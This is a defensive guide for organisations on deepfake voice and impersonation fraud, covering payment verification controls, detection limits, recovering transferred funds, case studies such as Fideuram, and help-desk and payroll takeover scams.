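Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, played real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people. Listeners spotted the synthetic clips 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The synthetic speech came from software that is now several years old and did not imitate anyone the listeners knew.

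Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran a test closer to this kind of fraud in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. When participants compared a voice clone with a recording of the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a clone as AI-made about 60% of the time. Software has since improved, and Clark and colleagues' 2026 clones scored higher for similarity than real clips of the same person.

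These tests are an imperfect guide to how well employees would spot a fake on a real call. An employee can ask questions and may know the boss's voice well, which should help. But the participants knew some clips were fake, sat in quiet rooms and risked nothing, while an employee expects calls to be real, hears them over a compressed phone line and is under pressure. Overconfidence is another problem. In *Fooled twice*, a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 210 people watched videos, did little better than chance at spotting deepfakes and overestimated how well they had done. An employee who is sure she would recognize a fake sees less reason to call back and check.

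Even if finance staff could recognize 80% of voice clones, which is a generous assumption, a gang that calls thousands of companies would still get past one employee in five. This is the main reason official guidance relies on procedure. The FBI's standing advice on business email compromise is to verify a payment request in person or by calling a known number, and OWASP's guide also puts fixed procedures ahead of spotting fakes. A procedure that works only when employees are suspicious still depends on their noticing the fake, so its trigger should be a feature of the payment, such as a new account, rather than a feeling about the caller.

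### Callback to a number already held

The employee ends the conversation before calling back. On the callback, she asks the supposed sender for the amount, payee and purpose without supplying any of them, and logs the answer. This stops any impostor who controls only the incoming channel, however good the voice is, because the callback reaches the real person.

The most common mistake is calling a number that came with the request. A phone number in a nondisclosure agreement or an email signature leads back to the thief, and caller ID proves nothing because software can fake it. Heaton recommends never trusting an adviser introduced by the supposed boss. Staff should find the law firm's number themselves and call the switchboard. For solicitors in England and Wales, they can use the regulator's register. Calling the firm this way would have uncovered the alleged scheme, because the lawyers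 existed and could have denied knowing about the deal.

A callback can also fail because nobody answers. Fraudsters can choose a day when the chief executive is on a plane, and an employee with a deadline may take silence as permission. The rule should state that the payment waits if nobody answers, and name a deputy who can confirm it. The paper contact list guards against an intruder who has changed the online directory, but suppliers' records need protection too, so only a few people should be able to edit them. A thief who has taken over the executive's mobile number could answer the callback himself, so for very large sums staff can use a landline or speak to the person face to face.

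The hardest case is a request from a real sender who has been deceived. If a fake lawyer has convinced the chief executive to approve a fraudulent payment, the chief executive will sincerely confirm it when the employee calls back. The call only verifies who gave the order, so someone still has to check who will receive the money.

### Checking a new payee's account

A payee check establishes whether the account belongs to the person or company who should be paid. Staff contact the payee using details they already hold, such as the phone number on an old contract, and ask the payee to read out the account number. They do the same when a known supplier announces a change of bank. Brinsa suggests that someone who was not on the call should do the check, using information that the callers did not supply.

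Most banks in Britain compare the name the payer types with the name on the account and warn of a mismatch, and banks in the euro area now offer a similar check. These services do not cover most international transfers, and in a US wire transfer the receiving bank can usually rely on the account number even if the name is wrong. A mismatch is a strong reason to stop, but a match is weak evidence that the payment is safe, because thieves can register a company with a suitable name and open a mule account for it.

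Payee checks can also catch fraud that involves no conversation. Heaton describes a November 2026 warning from the Indian government to banks and fintech firms about attackers who use AI to get into payment systems and send money to accounts they control. Locking the payee list and alerting a second person to any change might stop these attacks. Calling the chief executive back would not, because nobody has impersonated the chief executive.

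### Dual approval

Dual approval adds protection only if the second person checks the request independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled caller deceives any one employee 30% of the time. If two employees judge the request separately, the caller deceives both 9% of the time. If the second approves because the first says that the chief executive called, the caller still succeeds 30% of the time.

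A fraudster can also deceive the second approver directly, as reportedly happened at the Italian private bank Fideuram. The caller may phone both people, or invite both to the same video meeting, where each is reassured by the other's acceptance. In a case like Arup's, a colleague who joined the call would have seen the same fake finance chief and might have approved all 15 transfers.

Organizations can reduce this risk by giving the two approvers different jobs. The first confirms the request through a callback, and the second confirms the payee's account without speaking to the original caller. Heaton's version requires one approver to be someone who did not take the request, and applies the same rule to any change in who may approve payments. Otherwise, a thief could ask for a new approver to be added, then use that person to release the money. The approvers also need separate logins,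 since a clerk who knows the manager's password can give both approvals.

A fraudster can get around a second approver by insisting on secrecy, as in the alleged script. Before any deal begins, a company can choose two or three people who may approve confidential payments and add them to the list of those allowed to know. An employee told to keep a payment secret can then reply that a named colleague already has clearance. A small charity or school with one bookkeeper could use a trustee or governor as the second approver.

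### Waiting periods

A waiting period delays a first payment to a new account, for example until the next working day. This leaves time for the callback to succeed and lets the employee think without the caller pressing her. It also makes an invented deadline easier to resist, because the employee can blame the rule.

A delay does not verify a payment request, so the organization must use the time for a callback and a payee check. A fraudster can make contact days before asking for the money, and an employee who believed him at first may still believe him after the wait. The rule should also count the total going to new accounts in a day or a week, since a thief can split a large sum to stay under a limit on single payments. The Arup money went out in transfers averaging about $1.7 million each.

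When a payment cannot wait, such as for a house purchase that completes at noon or an urgent order for medical supplies, the office can check the account when the contract is signed, days before the money is due. Heaton advises clients to get a solicitor's written assurance at the outset that the firm will never change its bank details by email or phone, and to ring the firm before sending money.

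### Shared questions and code words

Staff can ask a caller about a private memory or for a code word agreed in person, which a fraudster can't learn by cloning a voice. This takes seconds and avoids the delay of calling back. The FBI recommended in 2024 that families agree on a secret word for the same purpose.

A question used to check a caller's identity must have an answer that a stranger could not find. Birthdays, schools and holiday destinations are often on social media, and an intruder who reads the executive's email can look up recent conversations. Heaton advises directors and the finance team to agree on a phrase and never write it in an email. The caller should say the phrase, because a clerk who says it first and asks for confirmation has revealed it to a possible impostor.

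Code words also fail because people forget them or new staff never learn them. When a real director forgets one, the clerk learns to accept excuses. An organization should stop the request if the code word is wrong, and should still make the callback if it is correct. A correct code word does not show who owns the receiving account.

### The right to refuse a superior

Each of these controls requires a junior employee to delay someone who seems to outrank her. In *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa argues that after the lawyer's speech, even speaking quietly to a neighbour would feel like going around the chief executive. A formal right to refuse removes some of that pressure if the chief executive announces it personally and in advance.

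A usable announcement tells employees that the chief executive will never ask anyone to skip a payment check or hide a payment from the second approver, and that they should assume any such request is fake. A demand for secrecy then becomes a warning sign. A real director can always tell the second approver about the deal, as Heaton points out, so the rule barely hinders an honest one.

Written permission to refuse a payment request can fail if managers discourage staff from using it. If a finance director sighs at every callback, or has once pushed through a payment because it was urgent, staff learn that the rule can be ignored. Executives can show their support most convincingly by making a real request, waiting for the callback and thanking the caller. Staff also need a simple phrase for refusing, such as "I'll call you back on your usual number", which a clerk can say to an impostor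 or the real chief executive without accusing either.

### Live detection software

Live detection software analyses a call or video meeting and warns when the voice or face seems synthetic. Its advantages are that it does not depend on the employee's suspicion and can detect traces in the signal that people cannot hear or see. It could also flag a false instruction that triggers no payment rule, such as a request for a list of suppliers. It is more useful to large call centres, which speak to thousands of strangers, than to an office that can ring its own finance director to check.

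Laboratory results are a poor guide to how well deepfake detectors catch real fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on video, audio and images that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, freely available detectors scored 50% lower for video and 48% lower for audio than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts, who have more time than a clerk on a live call. New voice models can make existing detectors less accurate, so a buyer should ask for results on recent tools and on compressed phone audio.

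False alarms are also a problem, because real fraud is rare. Suppose an office gets 1,000 relevant calls a month and uses software that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine calls (all invented figures). If one fake call arrives every two years, the office will see about 480 false alarms for each fake call. At ten minutes a callback, staff would spend 80 hours on false alarms over those two years. That is manageable, but many people would stop checking after the first hundred.

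The software also can't detect a deepfake on a channel it doesn't monitor, so a fraudster can move the conversation to a personal mobile or a messaging app. Nor will the software find anything synthetic in an accomplice who plays the lawyer in his own voice, or in an email sent through a real signature service. Staff could also skip the callback because the software raised no alert. The safest arrangement is for staff to add a check when there is an alert and to complete all the usual checks when there isn't.

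### What a callback rule costs

These checks mainly take staff time, which an office can estimate in a few minutes. In this invented example, a finance office makes 400 payments a month and applies the rule to new payees, changed bank details and unusual requests from senior people.

| Item (invented figures) | Each month |
|---|---|
| Payments that trigger the rule | 40 |
| Clerk's callback and log entry, 10 minutes each | 6.7 hours |
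| Second approver's account check, 5 minutes each | 3.3 hours |
| Staff cost at $45 an hour | $450 |
| Late fees and lost discounts on delayed payments | $100 |
| Total | $550 |

The rule costs $6,600 a year. The average business email compromise complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved about $123,000, so preventing one such loss would pay for more than 18 years of checks. A hospital system ten times as busy would spend $66,000 a year, and preventing a loss like the one alleged in Missouri would pay for about 73 years of checks.

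This comparison slightly overstates the rule's value, because it assumes that a fraud was coming and that the callback would have stopped it. If the rule stops four frauds in five, it breaks even when the office would otherwise lose $123,000 about once every 15 years. If the bank could have recovered half the money anyway, the rule breaks even at about one such fraud every seven or eight years. A small office that rarely pays anyone new may face a lower risk, but it would also make far fewer than 40 callbacks.

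An office can cut the cost by checking only payments above a minimum amount. If 15 of the 40 payments exceed it, the yearly cost falls to about $2,500, and the rule breaks even if it prevents one loss in roughly 50 years. Smaller frauds would go unchecked, though, and a fraudster who changes a supplier's bank details may receive many small payments before the real supplier complains. The office can keep most of the saving by checking every change of bank details, whatever the amount, and applying the minimum only to one-off payments.

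## Recovering money after a fraudulent transfer

When a false order gets past the callback and the second approver, the organization may still recover the money if it acts before the money leaves the account that first received it.

### The first hours

The steps below begin when an employee realizes that a payment was fraudulent. One person should phone the bank while another starts the police report, because each can take half an hour.

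| Step | What to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Call the bank's fraud desk | Give the amount, time, payment reference, and the name and number of the receiving account |
| 2. Request a recall | Ask the bank to send it at once and to phone the receiving bank as well |
| 3. Report to the police | Choose the unit that can reach the receiving bank |
| 4. Stop pending payments | Hold everything due to the same payee and any other new payee |
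| 5. Preserve the evidence | Save messages, call logs, documents and approval records |
| 6. Tell the insurer | Phone the claims line the same day and confirm in writing |
| 7. Protect the employee | Name one manager as their contact and make sure they are not left alone |

In the first minute of the first call, the caller should ask the bank to hold any payments still in the queue. Each fraudulent transfer needs its own recall, so the caller needs a full list of them. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), a thief who takes over an account may send 50 or more payments to different banks at the same time.

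Local police rarely have a direct contact at a foreign bank. In the United States, the right place to report the fraud is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports online, whatever the amount. *How to Respond and Develop a Plan for BEC*, a guide from the Florida bank BankUnited, recommends also calling the regional FBI office and local police if a foreign transfer exceeds $50,000. In England and Wales, the national reporting service is Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud.

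Nobody should tell the fraudster that the company has found out, since an accomplice could then empty the account sooner. The employee should save WhatsApp conversations first, because the sender can set messages to disappear. Staff should coordinate by phone in case an intruder is reading the company's email.

### How a recall travels between banks

A recall is a sending bank's request that the receiving bank freeze a transfer and return it. The victim's bank usually sends the request over the network that carried the payment. For most foreign transfers this is SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. The receiving bank freezes whatever is left of the money and decides whether to send it back, often after asking the account holder to agree.

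The receiving bank can often refuse a recall, because it owes the money to its own customer, who could sue if the payment turned out to be genuine. It may therefore ask the victim's bank for a letter of indemnity (also called a hold harmless letter), a promise to cover its losses if the recall was a mistake. The victim's bank will usually want the same promise from the victim. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to ask for this letter when they request the recall. The plan should name someone who can sign it at short notice, including at weekends.

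A recall cannot recover money that has left the mule account. Suppose $600,000 arrives at 11 a.m., and by 2 p.m. the mule has sent $200,000 to each of two other banks and spent $150,000 on cryptocurrency. The first bank can freeze only the remaining $50,000. The other two banks have received no recall, because the victim's bank does not know they are involved, and the transfers look ordinary to them. Someone has to find out from the first bank where the money went and then request a freeze at the other two, often with help from the police or a court. No bank can freeze cryptocurrency in the thief's own wallet, but an exchange can freeze what a customer keeps on the exchange.

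Reporting a fraudulent transfer can also help later victims. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI got the bank to freeze it. The account's owner was also a victim of a scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the Oregon bank whether the order was genuine, and the Oregon bank recalled the wire.

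### The Financial Fraud Kill Chain

The FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain is a procedure that supplements the recall by using direct contacts at banks and foreign agencies to get stolen money frozen. The bureau's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, runs it from the complaint center.

For money sent to a US account, the team checks whether the complaint meets its criteria, passes the transaction details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. When the bank replies, the team informs the FBI field office. If the complaint or the bank identifies another account the money has moved to, the team can request a freeze there too.

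The foreign route has stricter conditions. According to the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*, the team first checks that a complaint is complete and meets its thresholds. The request then goes through the Rapid Response Team at FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, which contacts its counterparts abroad. FinCEN encourages foreign authorities to stop a payment under their own laws but cannot order them to.

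Lewis Brisbois' *The Financial Fraud Kill Chain*, a law firm's guide, lists four conditions for the foreign route:

- The wire is for $50,000 or more.
- It went to another country.
- The bank has already started a SWIFT recall.
- The wire went out within the last 72 hours.

ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), from the trade association of US title insurers, gives the same list. The 72 hours start when the transfer is made, not when the fraud is discovered, so a company that sends a wire late on Friday and finds the fraud on Monday morning has only a few hours left. Victims who miss the deadline or the minimum should still report. Lewis Brisbois warns that recovery is far less likely after 72 hours, and uncertain even before then.

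In 2025 the team froze about $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to steal in the cases it took on. The FBI publishes the amount thieves tried to steal through the domestic route and in total. The foreign figure below is the total minus the domestic amount.

| Route | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
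| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

The average foreign case involved about $1 million, more than four times the domestic average.

### What the 58% leaves out

The 58% covers only the cases in which the team acted, and the team took on only complaints that were complete and met its criteria. It is therefore a poor estimate for a company that finds a fraud after three weeks. The money the team froze equals about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year. It equals 22% of the $3.05 billion in reported losses from business email compromise, but some of the frozen money came from technical support scams and account takeovers, so the team froze a smaller share of those losses than 22%.

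The rate is also a share of the money, not of the victims. Freezing one $6 million wire counts as much as freezing sixty wires of $100,000 each, so the rate could be good in a year when most victims got nothing back.

Frozen money has also not yet been returned to victims. Courts and banks may take months to decide who owns it, especially when one account holds money from several victims. FinCEN (2026) reported that its program for money sent abroad had stopped $1.8 billion since 2015 and recovered over $1 billion, for 5,790 victims. If a similar share of the foreign money frozen in 2025 is recovered, victims will get back about 30% of what they sent abroad in those cases. The estimate is rough because some of the $1.8 billion may still be returned.

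The figure also does not show how much the Kill Chain adds to an ordinary recall, since banks might have frozen some of the money anyway. One case suggests that it helps. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a thief posing as their lawyers. The real lawyers contacted the receiving bank several times without result. After the buyers filed a complaint, the FBI asked for a freeze and learned that the full amount was on hold.

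### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Fideuram lost the money, based on a seizure decree of the Milan court. The decree describes what investigators believe happened, and no trial has tested their account.

On 23 February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then the chairman, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. The number was not the one Molesini had for Messina, but the tone and the references were familiar. The sender said the group was urgently buying an international bank and had to make the payments through Fideuram to keep the deal secret.

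A man posing as Paolo Nastasi, a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, then contacted Molesini and asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement. He also sent eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead and a power of attorney that appeared to be signed by Intesa's top managers. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports that Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognized his voice on the phone. The fraudsters had cloned the voice, and the real Nastasi knew nothing about the deal.

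The fraudsters also sent a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, who would make the payments. Posing as the chief executive, they told him that Molesini would be in touch about urgent and confidential transfers. When Molesini did get in touch, the finance head took his request as confirmation. Because Molesini himself believed the deal was real, the finance head would have had to call the chief executive to uncover the fraud.

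| Date | Transfers | Destination | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | A Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI | €4.98 million |
| 24 February | 6 | Other Portuguese companies | About €47.6 million (by subtraction) |
| 25 February | 4 | A company's account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong | €42.565 million |
| Total | 11 | | €95.18 million |

On 25 February Banco BPI told Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Fideuram then uncovered the fraud through internal checks and contacted the other banks. All of the Hong Kong money came back. Another €13.1 million was still at Banco BPI, where the authorities blocked it. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that Milan prosecutors reached that money by working with magistrates in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

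Fideuram recovered everything it had sent on the last day, while the authorities blocked about a quarter of the €52.6 million sent on the two days before. The difference fits the way recalls work, since the Hong Kong money had the least time to move. But the transfers went to different banks in different countries, and the sudden arrival of €42.6 million may have made the staff in Hong Kong cautious without any warning from Italy.

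About €39.5 million is missing, according to the decree's figures. Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026) reports that the money passed through Malta, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, a Canadian money transfer platform and two Bitcoin wallets. The decree identifies only one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli man. Investigators traced at least $4,260 to an online casino account in his name, but have not yet established whether he controlled the account or what part he played.

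Italian newspapers broadly confirm these figures, but they give round numbers and no daily sums. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Voce falsa dell'AD di Intesa con l'IA* (2026) puts the missing sum at €39 million, while other accounts, which largely follow Corriere della Sera, put it at €36 million. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports €59 million recovered, including more than €40 million from China and €13 million in Portugal. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) also reports €36 million missing but only about €53 million recovered, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Part of the gap may be money that investigators found after the decree.

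Milan prosecutors are investigating two similar frauds, which they have not linked to Fideuram. In one, a bank manager allegedly authorized about €24 million in May 2026. The money passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona.

### Two cases in Singapore

Police in Singapore and Hong Kong have frozen money after it left the first account. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* describes a fraud against the finance director of a multinational company in March 2025. On 24 March he received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as a chief financial officer, and someone posing as a lawyer had him sign a nondisclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive. On 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 to a local company account that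 was a mule account.

When the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March, he became suspicious and alerted his bank, HSBC, which told the police's Anti-Scam Centre. By then all but about US$5,000 had moved to Hong Kong, so recalling the money from the first account would have recovered almost none of it. Singapore's police traced the money and called their counterparts in Hong Kong, who withheld all of it on 28 March, two days after the transfer.

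The second case was much larger. In April 2026 the chief executive of a Singapore firm took a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman at headquarters, who asked him to fund an acquisition. Fintech News Singapore reports that the firm sent US$36.3 million to two local accounts between 13 and 17 April. The chief executive discovered the fraud when he later checked with the real chairman. Police seized US$9.7 million in the local accounts. About US$26.5 million had already gone to Hong Kong, where authorities froze over US$11.1 million in bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

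Police secured about 57% of the money in the larger case and all of it in the smaller one. The firm had been sending money for up to five days, which gave the thieves more time to move the early transfers. The chief executive made the right check, but only after the money had gone.

In another case from April 2026, a Singapore commodity trader sent US$6.6 million to Oman after an email from a fake supplier, discovered the fraud the next day and recovered all the money. These examples may give too hopeful a picture, because police publicize their successes. Singapore and Hong Kong also belong to FRONTIER+, a network of anti-scam centers in seven jurisdictions, and police elsewhere may not be able to get a Hong Kong account frozen overnight.

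### Who bears the rest

The organization usually bears whatever the banks and police do not recover, unless its insurance covers the loss.

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, adopted by the states, governs business wire transfers. If an employee with authority to pay sends the wire, the law treats it as the employer's own order, even if a thief deceived the employee. If an intruder sends the wire with a stolen login, the bank generally has to refund it unless it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Federal protections against unauthorized electronic transfers cover consumers but not companies, schools or hospitals.

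Claims against the receiving bank rarely succeed. Studco, a building products company, paid more than $550,000 into a credit union account whose holder's name did not match the payee named on the transfers. It won at trial, but a federal appeals court reversed the judgment in 2025 because Studco had not shown that the credit union actually knew about the mismatch. A defrauded company that was paying a genuine invoice may also still owe the supplier the money.

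British law is more generous to small victims. Since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse consumers, businesses with fewer than ten staff and charities with an income below £1 million when a fraudster tricks them into sending money. The limit is £85,000 a claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rules cover only payments within Britain, and a bank may refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent. A small charity could therefore recover a typical loss, but a hospital trust, a university or a firm of 50 people could not use the scheme.

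Larger British organizations have to rely on the general law. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023) the Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a payment that its customer has authorized, even if a fraudster deceived the customer. The court let the claim continue on one point, whether the bank should have acted faster to recover the money once it knew of the fraud. A company should therefore record the exact time of its first call to the bank and the name of the person who answered.

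Whether insurance covers the loss depends on the wording of the policy. Many crime policies cover "computer fraud" or "funds transfer fraud", but insurers have argued that these clauses apply to hacking and not to payments an employee makes willingly. US courts have split on the question. In 2018 a federal appeals court found that the software company Medidata was covered for about $4.8 million it lost to fraudulent emails sent in its president's name. In 2016 another appeals court ruled against the oil company Apache. A caller had asked Apache to change a supplier's bank details, and an employee checked the request by phoning a number on the fraudsters' letter.

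Companies can extend their insurance to cover what insurers call social engineering fraud, in which a thief deceives an employee into sending money. The extension often has a much lower limit than the main policy, commonly $100,000 to $250,000, and the insurer may pay only if staff called back to verify the request before sending the money. Suppose a clinic with a $250,000 limit loses $600,000 and recovers $250,000 through its bank. The insurer pays at most $250,000 of the remaining $350,000, so the clinic loses at least $100,000. If the clerk skipped a required callback, the clinic may lose the full $350,000.

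Organizations should therefore read the callback condition before an incident and copy it into their payment rule. After a fraud, they should report it to the insurer the same day, since late notice can give the insurer a reason to refuse the claim. They should also ask the insurer before accepting any settlement, because it may have a right to a share of the recovered money.

### The employee who sent the money

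An employee who discovers that they have sent a large sum to thieves may wait until the next morning to report it because they fear losing their job. That delay may do more harm than the original mistake, because the money can leave the mule account overnight. The plan should promise in advance that the organization will not punish an honest employee who reports a mistaken payment at once. Nobody has measured how much such a promise speeds up reporting, but it costs little.

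The employee who made the transfer is the main witness on the day the fraud is discovered. A manager who was not involved should take their account early, in private, and write down the calls and messages in order. The employee should not have to run the recall alone or explain the loss to colleagues. The insurer and police will want to know whether an insider helped, so the manager should tell the employee that these questions are routine and that nobody has accused them. The company may need to suspend the employee's payment access in case the thieves also have the login. If so, it should explain why and treat the second approver the same way.

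Neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, and the bank has apparently taken no action against him. He resigned on 12 March, about two weeks after the last transfer, and the bank cited personal reasons.

Suing the employee is rarely worthwhile. Peebles Media, a Scottish publisher, lost money when fraudsters sent emails in its managing director's name. It sued the former employee who had made the payments, seeking about £108,000, but a judge in Edinburgh rejected the claim in 2019. Discipline makes sense when an employee knowingly bypassed a rule that managers enforced. If staff routinely skipped callbacks, punishing the one clerk who was deceived would teach the others to hide mistakes.

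### Recovery scams

Other criminals soon approach fraud victims and offer to recover their money for a fee. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion, which may include some of what victims lost the first time. The scammers pose as law firms or government officials, including, in one scheme, staff of the FBI's complaint center. Most target people who have lost cryptocurrency, but a hospital whose loss has been in the news is also easy to find, and the original thieves already know the amount, the date and the bank.

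The police do not charge victims for returning stolen money, so a demand for a fee, a tax or a deposit is a strong sign of fraud. A genuine bank may ask the organization to sign an indemnity, but it does not need a payment to a new account before releasing a refund. The finance director should handle every offer to help recover the money and call the police officer or bank at a number from the original case file. If the organization wants to hire a lawyer or a tracing firm, it should choose one itself, check the lawyer with the professional regulator, and make the same callback and account check as for any new supplier before paying.

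## Impostors at the help desk, in payroll, in hiring and in enrolment

Some impostors ask for a new password, a job or a place on a course rather than a payment, and the loss follows days or months later. The employee who grants the request usually works in IT, HR or admissions, handles many genuine requests like it every week, and may never have heard of the finance office's callback rule.

### A caller asks the help desk for a reset

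Hospital staff usually sign in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a registered phone. This multi-factor authentication stops a thief who has only the password. Because phones break, the help desk can register a new one. A caller who persuades the help desk to reset the password and register a different phone gets past both checks in a few minutes.

HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity center, described callers with a local area code who posed as hospital finance employees. They knew the staff number and the last four digits of the Social Security number of the employee they were impersonating, said their phone was broken, and got the help desk to register a new one. They then used the employee's access to redirect payments due to the hospital. HC3 mentioned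 voice cloning only as something attackers might try. According to Paubox, which sells email security to healthcare providers, the department has said it is unknown whether the attackers used AI in these cases.

Callers now also pose as clinicians. Some exploit a hospital's wish to put patients first, for example by claiming that a surgeon is locked out before an operation, according to Paubox's summary of an August 2026 paper from Health-ISAC, a network through which health organizations share warnings.

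A caller used a similar story at a healthcare provider in December 2025. Briefly's *Payroll pirates conned the help desk, stole employee's pay* reports that the caller posed as a physician who could not log in and had patients to see immediately. The help desk reset the password and the second sign-in step. *When Paychecks Become the Prize*, by Binary Defense, the security company that investigated, reports that the thief then registered new sign-in devices and connected through the provider's virtual desktop, a remote computer inside its network. The payroll system therefore accepted the connection as internal, and the physician's salary went to another bank account.

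Neither account mentions AI. A voice clone would have made little difference, because a help desk that serves hundreds of doctors does not know most of their voices. A clone would not have changed the response either.

HC3 recommended calling back the number on record, and warned that the caller may claim to be too busy to answer. A caller who says their phone is broken also has an excuse not to answer. In either case, the help desk can ring the ward's landline and ask the nurse in charge whether the doctor is there, which an impostor cannot fake from outside. The American Hospital Association also suggests contacting the employee's supervisor or asking the employee to show identification on a video call, and reports that one large health system now requires staff to appear in person. The video call has become the weakest of these checks, because an impostor can use a live face swap. Personal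 details such as Social Security digits are weaker still, since the callers in 2024 already had them.

The help desk can also meet the urgent need without granting the reset. A surgeon about to operate is in the building, so a colleague can open the patient's record while an IT employee walks to the operating theatre. A caller who refuses this help and insists on registering a new phone is probably an impostor. If a doctor is on call at home, a supervisor can phone the number the hospital already has on file, and the help desk can grant access that expires the next morning, when the doctor comes in with identification.

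### Suspending an account without cutting off patient records

A hospital that discovers it has reset a doctor's login for an impostor has to remove the intruder while the real doctor may be treating a patient. Health-ISAC's *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* (2026) describes how ReliaQuest, a security company, limited the damage from an impostor's calls. On 22 August 2026 a caller posing as a named member of the security staff phoned ReliaQuest employees. One employee entered a password on a fake sign-in page and approved the prompt on their phone. The intruder could see a menu of applications but could not open any, because the company allowed access only from devices it managed. Responders isolated the account and ended its sessions, and the company's services kept running. Health-ISAC does not mention AI in this case.

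A hospital can apply the same idea by closing the intruder's route before it touches the doctor's:

1. End the account's sessions on devices the hospital does not manage and on the virtual desktop. Delete any sign-in device registered since the suspect call. A session on a ward computer can stay open for now.
2. Phone the ward's landline and ask the nurse in charge whether the doctor is on shift and needs patient records.
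3. Take a temporary login to the doctor and check their badge. The login should open only the records and prescribing systems, work only on ward computers and expire at the end of the shift.
4. Lock the original account everywhere, including email and payroll.
5. Find out which patient records the intruder opened, and tell the privacy officer the same day.

If the temporary login is slow to arrive, a colleague can open the record under their own name and enter orders while the doctor stands beside them. Staff should not lend each other logins, because the record would then show the wrong prescriber. A small hospital whose software cannot tell managed devices from others has to lock the whole account at the first step. It should prepare temporary logins in advance and give the night supervisor a few in sealed envelopes. US hospitals can add this arrangement to the emergency record-access procedure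 that privacy rules already require.

The privacy officer needs the list of opened records quickly because US hospitals generally have to notify patients of a breach within 60 days of discovering it.

### Salaries sent to a thief's account

In October 2025 Microsoft described a group that had been stealing the salaries of US university staff. Since March the group had taken over 11 accounts at three universities and used them to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. Some emails warned of an illness on campus, and others mentioned a misconduct report or a change in pay. Links in the emails led to pages that captured the employee's password and sign-in code. Some of the accounts had no second sign-in step.

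The group then opened Workday, a widely used HR and payroll system, and replaced the employee's bank details. Workday emails employees about such changes, so the group first set up a rule in the victim's mailbox that deleted those messages. It also registered its own phone numbers for sign-in codes, so it could return later. Microsoft stressed that the group had not exploited any flaw in Workday. It published no total for the stolen wages. The group used the 11 accounts to send phishing emails, so they are not a count of employees who lost pay.

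Microsoft did not report any AI use. The emails were good enough to fool some staff, but a person could have written them, and the response would be the same if a chatbot had.

Other groups reach the same payroll systems in other ways. Okta's *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks* describes callers who get a password reset, register their own sign-in device and then look for payroll software. Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* covers similar thefts from employees in Canada. A university that trains staff only to recognize phishing emails would not be prepared for these callers.

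For each affected account, Microsoft recommends these steps in order:

1. Reset the password and end all active sessions.
2. Review the account's sign-in devices and remove any that the employee does not recognize.
3. Restore the original bank details and tell the payroll office.
4. Delete any mailbox rules the thief created.
5. Confirm that the employee has set up a secure sign-in method again.

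This order makes sense because a thief who is still signed in can undo the correction. If the payroll run is that afternoon, there may not be time to follow it, so one person should phone the payroll office and have it freeze the employee's payment while another works through the list. The payroll office should then search for other employees whose pay goes to the same account, and IT should search for other mailboxes that received the phishing email. In one attack, the group emailed 500 people at one organization, and about 10% reported the email as suspicious. Those roughly 50 reports are enough for IT to delete the email from the other mailboxes if someone reads them promptly.

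If the salary has already gone to a thief, the employer should ask the bank to recall it and should pay the employee again without waiting for the result. Employers generally still owe wages that a thief diverted, and a cleaner or junior lecturer may be unable to pay the rent without them.

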